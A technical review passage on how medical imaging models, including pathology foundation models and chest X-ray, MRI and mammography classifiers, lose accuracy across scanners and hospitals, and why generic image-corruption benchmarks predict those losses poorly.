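*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models and 34 centres with a benchmark called PathoROB. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that models trained on more data tended to score higher (ρ = 0.692). The first index used a different scale, so Virchow2's 1.2 can't be compared with these scores. According to a figure caption reprinted in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical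 AI*, the centre that most patches came from could be recovered from every model's features.

PathoROB also gives an idea of how well one real test predicts another. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) list scores for ten models on each of its three datasets in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. The rank correlations between datasets, calculated from their table, are 0.67, 0.79 and 0.82. Most of this agreement comes from three models that do badly on all three datasets (Phikon, Phikon-v2 and GigaPath). Among the other seven, the correlations are 0.07, 0.54 and 0.57. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also concludes that no model is uniformly robust and that where a model fails depends partly on the dataset. A generic corruption score probably would not predict how models rank at a new centre much better than results from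 other real centres do.

### Comparing the published orders

No published study appears to report a correlation between corruption scores and paired-scanner or cross-centre results for the same foundation models. Published results overlap for a few models, but the tests of real differences do not agree even among themselves:

| Model | Robustness index, de Jong and colleagues | Accuracy of predicting the centre | PathoROB score | CoV across scanners |
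|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | – | 0.948 | 0.811 | 0.324 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.987 | 0.476 | 0.389 |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.956 | – | 0.401 |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.932 | – | 0.443 |
| GigaPath | – | 0.934 | 0.622 | 0.450 |

The three models with a published value of the first index rank in exactly the reverse order on agreement between scanners. Across all five, the models whose features reveal the centre least tend to show less agreement between scanners (ρ = −0.60). H-Optimus-0 ranks first on both PathoROB and the scanner test, but Phikon and GigaPath rank differently on the two. All of this could be chance, since two unrelated orderings of five models would have a correlation of −0.60 or lower about 18% of the time. The tests also measure different things, since centres differ in staining and patients, and the scanner test depends on a particular classifier.

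Ebbert and Della Corte come closest to testing the same foundation models both ways. They tested seven models on recognising growth patterns of cancer in nine prostate slides from one hospital, holding out one slide at a time for testing. They repeated the test with seven image alterations, including noise, colour changes and a combination of all the others. Under the combined alteration, the two Virchow models lost the most accuracy on the held-out slides, and UNI2 was the only model to gain. Virchow and UNI2 have the same robustness index, 0.93, and Virchow2 has the highest of all, so the index did not predict which models would lose accuracy under synthetic changes. The comparison is weak, partly because there are so few slides and partly because they apparently altered the training patches as well as the test patches.

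Their results also suggest that a model can do well on new slides even if its features identify the slide they came from. HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue, had the features that best identified the slide (90.3% accuracy), but it was also the most accurate on held-out slides, at 59.7% against 51.9% for the next best. A classifier can ignore information about the slide or hospital if the features also encode the disease well.

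PathMNIST, the pathology set in MedMNIST-C, could provide another small cross-site comparison if its test patches come from a different centre than its training patches. But Di Salvo and colleagues publish each architecture's results only as an average over all 12 datasets, so the architectures can't be ranked on PathMNIST. They do report that, for one ResNet-18 tested on corrupted PathMNIST images, training with MixUp raised AUC by 3.4 points and training with CutMix lowered it by 1.5. In the MRI study by Vaish and colleagues, CutMix also did poorly under corruption but gave the best results on scans from elsewhere. The corresponding clean PathMNIST scores would show whether pathology follows the same pattern.

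### A scanner change that looks like an offset

If a new scanner simply added the same amount to the features of every patch, a hospital could subtract it and keep using its old classifier. Filiot and colleagues found signs of such an offset. They used PLISM, a public dataset with tissue from 46 organs, stained under 13 conditions and scanned on seven devices. For one stain, they plotted the features of 225 patches of colorectal cancer from H-Optimus-0 in two dimensions, with a separate plot for each scanner. The clouds of points had similar shapes but different positions, which suggests

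$$z_s(x)\approx z_0(x)+b_s ,$$

where $z_s(x)$ is the feature vector of tissue $x$ on scanner $s$, $z_0(x)$ is the vector on a reference scanner, and $b_s$ is an offset that doesn't depend on the tissue. The plot covers one model, one stain and the two directions in which the features vary most, so smaller differences that do depend on the tissue would not be visible.

Filiot and colleagues argue that correcting the final features can remove only part of the shift. They base this on a retrieval test with SCORPION, in which the model must find the same piece of tissue in another scanner's image among very similar neighbours. They then fine-tuned H-Optimus-0 without diagnostic labels. This raised mean average precision from 0.91 to about 0.99, and good matches appeared roughly eight layers earlier in the network. However, they did not test the original network with corrected features, so the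 experiment doesn't show how much a simple correction would help.

PathoROB provides better evidence. Kömen and colleagues found that correcting models after training considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, performance still dropped between centres even when Kömen and colleagues corrected both the stain colours and the features.

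One reason is that an average over a hospital's slides reflects its patients as well as its scanner. In an invented example, a feature is 10 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and a new scanner adds 2 to both. Half of the patches at the old hospital show tumour, so the average is 5. At the new hospital only a fifth do, so the average is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. After each hospital subtracts its own average, the tumour value is 5 at the old hospital and 8 at the new one, so the correction has increased the difference from 2 to 3. Scanning the same slides on both devices avoids this, because the mix of tissue is then identical. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses SCORPION's paired scans to compare mean subtraction with more flexible corrections, which can also rescale features or shrink selected directions.

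Fine-tuning improved the PathoROB scores of all ten models that Filiot and colleagues tried, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81 and GigaPath from 0.62 to 0.89. The original Phikon improved less, from 0.48 to 0.63, and on patches from five Dutch centres it still scored only 0.24.

Phikon-v2's features for those Dutch patches suggest that much of a centre's signature can come from its scanner. Before fine-tuning, patches from three centres that used the same scanner formed one cluster, while two centres with other scanners each had a separate cluster. After fine-tuning, patches from different centres mixed and separated into tumour and normal tissue instead, although Filiot and colleagues had not fine-tuned the model on images from these centres.

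Making the features less sensitive to scanners did not generally make them less useful. The average score over 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9% to 56.6%, with gains for all ten models, and predictions of gene activity improved for nine. In another fine-tuning study, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter with strong image augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*). Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that PathoROB's index does not directly measure how well a classifier for a particular task, such as predicting survival, maintains its performance when the site changes.

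## What a change of hospital or device alters that a generic corruption does not

Scanning one slide on several machines changes only the scanner, but moving a model to a new hospital usually also changes the patients, the frequency of disease and the people who assign the labels. A corruption test changes none of these, because it only applies one function (or, for noise, one random rule) to every test image.

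Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, offer a way to write the difference down. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. If the label comes from a biopsy, the disease shapes the anatomy and the anatomy shapes the image. The joint distribution at hospital $D$ is then

$$P_D(X,Y,Z)=P_D(Y)\,P_D(Z\mid Y)\,P_D(X\mid Z).$$

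If someone reads the label off the image, as when a radiologist outlines a tumour, the label comes last:

$$P_D(X,Y,Z)=P_D(Z)\,P_D(X\mid Z)\,P_D(Y\mid X).$$

A new hospital can change any of these factors. Castro and colleagues name five kinds of shift:

| Shift | What changes | Kind of label | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | $P(X\mid Z)$ | Either | Scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol |
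| Population | $P(Z)$ | Read from the image | Age, sex, diet, ethnicity |
| Prevalence | $P(Y)$ | Independent of the image | Share of patients with the disease |
| Manifestation | $P(Z\mid Y)$ | Independent of the image | How the disease appears in the body |
| Annotation | $P(Y\mid X)$ | Read from the image | Grading policy, annotator's experience |

A corruption changes only $P(X\mid Z)$, so it is a special case of acquisition shift whose form the programmer chose. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses a coarser scheme, which groups differences between scanners with differences in how tumours look, as changes in $P(X\mid Y)$. Blur also changes $P(X\mid Y)$, so that scheme puts a blurred image and an unfamiliar tumour subtype in the same category, whereas separating the anatomy $Z$ from the image $X$ distinguishes them.

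Even under acquisition shift, corruption scores can differ from scores at a new hospital because the labels are made differently. A corruption test keeps the label from the clean image, while a radiologist at a new hospital labels the image the new scanner produced. If a small nodule is invisible on that scanner, the radiologist may not record it, and a model that misses it is then scored as correct. The same miss on a blurred copy of an old image counts as an error because the label still includes the nodule.

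Some shifts need not harm a model. Castro and colleagues note that a well-fitted model stays valid under a pure population shift, provided the training patients cover the range of the new ones. Prevalence shift can be corrected if the new prevalence is known. For example, if an X-ray indicates a 50% probability of disease where half the patients are ill, the same X-ray indicates a 10% probability where one in ten is ill, because the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:9. Annotation and manifestation shift have no such general remedy.

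Moving a model to a new hospital or device changes several things at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes a skin-image model that moved from clinics in the United States to a teledermatology service in Australia and New Zealand. The cameras, patients, mix of diseases and season all changed.

How patients come to be scanned also matters. *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models for Screening-detected, Incidental, and Biopsied Pulmonary* (2025) compared eight models on lung nodules that doctors had found through screening, found by chance or sent for biopsy. No model performed best in every cohort. Models that read a single CT scan did well on screening nodules but not in other settings, while those that used earlier scans or other clinical data did comparatively well on nodules found by chance. All eight did poorly on biopsied nodules. The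 cohorts also came from different sites, so patient selection may not explain all of these differences. Still, blurring screening scans won't show how a model handles patients whose nodules were found by chance or sent for biopsy.

### Physical sources of acquisition shift

Pérez-García and colleagues list resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings among the properties that change under acquisition shift alone. Corruption tests usually vary one property at a time, but a real device tends to change several together, in ways that depend on how it forms the image.

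An X-ray detector records photons. A count that averages $N$ fluctuates by about $\sqrt N$, so the noise is 1% where 10,000 photons arrive and 10% where only 100 do. The noise is therefore relatively stronger behind dense tissue, which lets fewer photons through, and it varies with the patient, whereas a standard Gaussian noise corruption has the same strength everywhere. The vendor's software then processes the image. Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *Source Matters* that vendors widely use denoising to make images easier to read. They simulate this by removing the highest spatial frequencies, which removes fine detail along with the noise.

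In CT, a computer reconstructs each slice from many projections, so the noise in one measurement spreads across the slice. Juodelyte and colleagues describe photon noise as independent grain in X-rays but as streaks in CT. Radiology departments also choose a reconstruction kernel, a filter that trades sharpness against noise. A sharper kernel gives crisper edges but more noise. A blur corruption reduces both sharpness and noise, while a noise corruption adds noise without sharpening edges.

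The colour of a pathology image depends on both the stain and the scanner. The stains and scanners in the PLISM dataset can combine in 91 ways, and a single hue change reproduces few of them.

For MRI, Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, measured what a change of scanner and protocol does to one model. It rates shrinkage around the hippocampus from 0 to 4, as radiologists do when they assess dementia. They trained it on 1,568 scans from ADNI, an Alzheimer's research project that harmonised its scanning protocols. Weighted kappa measures its agreement with a neuroradiologist (1 is perfect, 0 is chance):

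| Test scans | Kappa | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI, held-out patients | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| AddNeuroMed, a research project with similar protocols | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| First memory clinic | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Second memory clinic | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The same neuroradiologist rated every scan, so differences between annotators can't explain the sharp drop in kappa at the first clinic. Field strength alone can't explain it either, because each clinic used a single 3-tesla scanner. The first clinic's images had visibly different tissue contrast, and the model rated their shrinkage too low. When Mårtensson and colleagues replaced some of the ADNI training scans with scans from other projects and clinics, keeping the training set the same size, kappa at the first clinic rose to as much as 0.58. A corruption score for the original model would have been the same for both clinics.

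Twelve people also had two scans on each of three scanners in a single day. The model's ratings barely changed between repeat scans on the same scanner. For some people, ratings from the 3-tesla scanner differed noticeably from those from the two 1.5-tesla scanners, but not always in the same direction, so changing the scanner did not shift the ratings by a fixed amount. These differences were small, though, and most of the 12 had multiple sclerosis, which the training patients did not have.

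A model can also perform better on patients unlike those it was trained on. The ADNI model was trained on an Alzheimer's cohort, but in a group of European clinics that included these two, it agreed better with the neuroradiologist on patients with Parkinson's dementia (0.69) or Lewy body dementia (0.63) than on those with Alzheimer's disease (0.51). Mårtensson and colleagues suggest this is because the Alzheimer's patients tended to have more severe shrinkage, which the model underrated most.

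### A mark that noise leaves intact

Two models can rank differently on a corruption test than at a new hospital if one of them relies on something that the corruption preserves but the new hospital lacks. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays show a disease, and a technician's mark appears on 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Model A uses fine lung texture. Model B predicts disease whenever the mark is present, so it is right 90% of the time at this hospital. The new hospital does not use the mark, so Model B never predicts disease there.

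| Accuracy (%) | Training hospital | Training hospital, with noise | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, texture | 88 | 66 | 85 |
| Model B, mark | 90 | 90 | 50 |

Noise hides the texture but not the mark, so the corruption test extends B's lead from 2 points to 24. At the new hospital, B classifies every patient as healthy, which is correct for only half of them. Stronger noise would make the test more misleading, because it would lower A's score without affecting B's as long as the mark stayed legible. Erasing the mark would reveal that B relies on it, but the developer would first have to suspect that it does.

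Juodelyte and colleagues deliberately built models like B by training networks to detect lung masses after adding an artifact to a chosen share of the training images that showed a mass. The artifact was a small tag, denoising or photon noise, and the last two were too faint to see. They tested the networks on one set of images that followed the same pattern as the training data and another in which only images without a mass had the artifact.

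On chest X-rays, a stronger link between artifact and label raised AUC on the first test set and lowered it on the second. On CT, networks pretrained on ImageNet had an AUC of 0.84 on the reversed test set when the tag had no link to the label in training, but 0.02 when every positive training image carried the tag. At 0.02, the networks gave almost every healthy slice a higher disease score than the diseased ones. The AUC of networks pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical images, fell to 0.22. With denoising, AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for the ImageNet networks and from 0.83 to 0.60 for the RadImageNet networks.

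The denoising result is the most relevant one for corruption tests because the damage came from a link between smoothing and diagnosis. Corruption tests also smooth images, often far more visibly, but they smooth healthy and diseased images alike, so they can't create or break such a link.

A complete reversal is harsher than anything a real hospital is likely to produce. The CT networks were also trained and tuned on only 500 slices. When the shortcut was patients' sex, which is more realistic, the gap between the two kinds of pretraining was smaller (0.12 on average) but still statistically significant. RadImageNet pretraining made networks less dependent on photon noise in CT but not in X-rays, which RadImageNet does not include.

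### Losses that depend on the pair of hospitals

If damage depends on what a model learned at one hospital and what is different at the next, the same architecture should do well after some moves and badly after others. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven convolutional architectures on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested each network on the other three. They conclude that losses depended more on the pair of datasets than on the architecture. These are the average losses in AUC over the seven architectures, calculated from their results:

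| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on NIH | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | – | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| NIH | 0.39 | 0.29 | – | 0.08 |
| PadChest | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.12 | – |

The same seven NIH networks lost 0.39 at Stanford (CheXpert) and 0.08 in Spain (PadChest). Direction also matters, since the loss was 0.11 from Stanford to Spain but 0.35 from Spain to Stanford. Across all 84 losses, the pair of datasets accounts for 59% of the variance and the architecture for 10%. The rest comes from particular combinations of dataset pair and architecture, and some of it may be due to the random seed.

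This limits how well any single corruption score could predict the losses, because a trained network has the same score at every hospital. In these data, even a score that perfectly predicted each network's average loss over its three new hospitals would explain only 31% of the variance in the individual losses (a correlation of 0.56), and no other single number per network could explain more.

A corruption score might still rank the networks correctly for one new hospital, but it can't do so for all of them, because the ranking changed from hospital to hospital. For networks trained on the same collection, the rank correlation between their AUCs at two new hospitals averaged 0.41 and ranged from −0.07 to 0.85. In-distribution AUC was an equally inconsistent predictor of the ranking. The ranking it gave nearly reversed between Stanford and Boston, but from Spain to Stanford its rank correlation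 with external AUC was 0.83.

Three of the 84 moves raised AUC. In one, ResNet-101 went from 0.816 at Stanford to 0.880 in Spain. On the same Spanish images, the smaller ResNet-50 from Stanford fell to 0.590, which suggests the images weren't easier for every model.

Some of these losses are suspiciously large. All seven NIH networks scored between 0.48 and 0.54 at Stanford, which is close to guessing, whereas Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet lost only 0.03 on the same move. Differences in how the two studies processed images or matched labels could explain much of that gap. Without the pairs that involve Stanford, the average losses still range from 0.08 to 0.39, so Stanford alone doesn't explain why the loss depends on the pair. That dependence may partly reflect how the collections were prepared rather than the hospitals themselves. Rafferty and Rajan note that the public datasets went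 through different downsampling and contrast normalisation before release, and a classifier they trained could distinguish the collections almost perfectly.

### The same X-rays with different labels

Annotation shift can lower a model's performance even when the images stay the same. Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, created such a shift with 6,724 hip X-rays. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which starts at 0 for a healthy joint. One version of the dataset counted grade 2 and above as diseased, while the other also included grade 1.

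About 7% of the hips are positive under the strict rule, and the proportions in the thesis imply about 20% under the looser one. A model that reproduced the strict rule perfectly would therefore find only about 35% of the cases that a hospital using the looser rule counts as disease. No blur, noise or contrast setting can simulate this, because the model's output on each image would be the same at both hospitals.

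The ranking of models can also change. A model that tends to call mild cases diseased looks worse under the strict rule and may look better under the looser one.

Ianatchkova trained a ResNet-18 on each version and tested both models on both versions. She measured the direction of errors as the share of predictions above the label minus the share below it. The model trained under the strict rule had a value of +0.12 under that rule and −0.02 under the looser one, so it shifted towards missing cases. The model trained under the looser rule had a value of +0.18 under the strict rule, so it raised too many alarms. A separate classifier trained to tell the two image sets apart was right 51% of the time, as expected for the same X-rays.

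She also tested the opposite case, in which she kept the labels and degraded the images with blur and lower contrast. The classifier now separated the two sets perfectly, but disease AUC stayed close to its original level. Unlike in the earlier case, where nobody could see the change in the images, the errors did not shift in opposite directions.

The experiment isolates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. Real hospitals would rarely differ by a whole grade on every image, and smaller differences in grading would be harder to separate from differences in prevalence. Ianatchkova's simulations also show that a scanner can produce a similar pattern of errors by changing how the disease itself looks.

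### Predictions from unlabelled target images

If the drop in performance depends on the new hospital or scanner, a useful forecast must draw on information about that hospital or scanner. One source is counterfactual images, made by a generator trained on the target scanner's images. It takes less work to run the existing model on unlabelled images from the new scanner and measure how its features or confidence change.

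In the 2025 conference abstract *Distance Metrics Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance of AI Oncology Models for Clinical Deployment*, Ahmed, Lu and Kalpathy-Cramer tested six distance metrics on 108,230 mammograms from 21,729 patients, taken on four scanners. They trained models to classify breast density using images from one scanner at a time, then compared the metrics with the models' actual performance across scanners. Three of the metrics used features and three used predicted probabilities.

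The best feature measure was transport distance. Treat each scanner's images as a cloud of points in feature space. The distance between clouds $P$ and $Q$ is the smallest average distance that the points must travel to turn one cloud into the other:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,[\,d(x,y)\,],$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over the ways of pairing points from the two clouds. For one-dimensional features of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scanner and 2, 3 and 4 on the new one, the distance is 1.

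The best probability measure was average thresholded confidence. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of the old scanner's images above it equals the model's accuracy on that scanner. The share of the new scanner's images above the same threshold is the forecast of the model's accuracy there. For example, if a model is 80% accurate on the old scanner, the developer sets the threshold so that 80% of that scanner's images exceed it. If only 70% of the new scanner's images exceed it, the forecast is 70%.

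| Measure | Average correlation with performance | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Transport distance | −0.977 | −0.975 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.962 | 0.900 |

These correlations are much higher than those for generic perturbations in the mammography experiment by Stammel and colleagues, and Ahmed and colleagues report that they held across architectures and repeat runs. They also show which scanner will be worse for a given model, which generic perturbations can't do.

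These correlations probably rest on very few points, however. With four scanners, one training run seems to supply at most four pairs of distance and performance. Two unrelated quantities would have a correlation of −0.975 or lower in about 1% of such runs, or in 7% if there were only three points. Agreement across several runs makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the runs share the same four scanners. If the training scanner is one of the points, a strong correlation is also easier to get, because that scanner's distance is zero and the model usually does best on it.

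The correlations rank scanners for a given model but can't be used to rank models for a given scanner, because a distance in one network's feature space isn't directly comparable with a distance in another's. A hospital would therefore need a separate calibration for each model, based on reliably labelled data from several scanners. Ahmed and colleagues propose using the method with such calibration plots, and they tested it on one dataset and one task.

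Distance also can't be negative, so a calibration line that links greater distance to worse performance will never predict a gain like the one on the IDC scanner. A harmless difference can make the distance large. If a scanner only added the same offset to every feature vector, as some pathology plots suggest, the distance would equal the length of the offset, even though subtracting the offset would solve the problem. And if the new clinic's patients had denser breasts, that would increase the distance even with the same scanner.

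Thresholded confidence can predict a gain, but it assumes that the model is less confident where it is wrong. Model B would violate that assumption because, at the hospital without the mark, it would call every patient healthy with the same confidence it had always had for unmarked X-rays. If that confidence was high, the method would forecast high accuracy when the actual accuracy was 50%.

Neither measure can detect Ianatchkova's annotation shift. The X-rays are the same under both annotation rules, so the transport distance is zero and the share of confident predictions doesn't change. Detecting the drop in performance requires labels from the new hospital.
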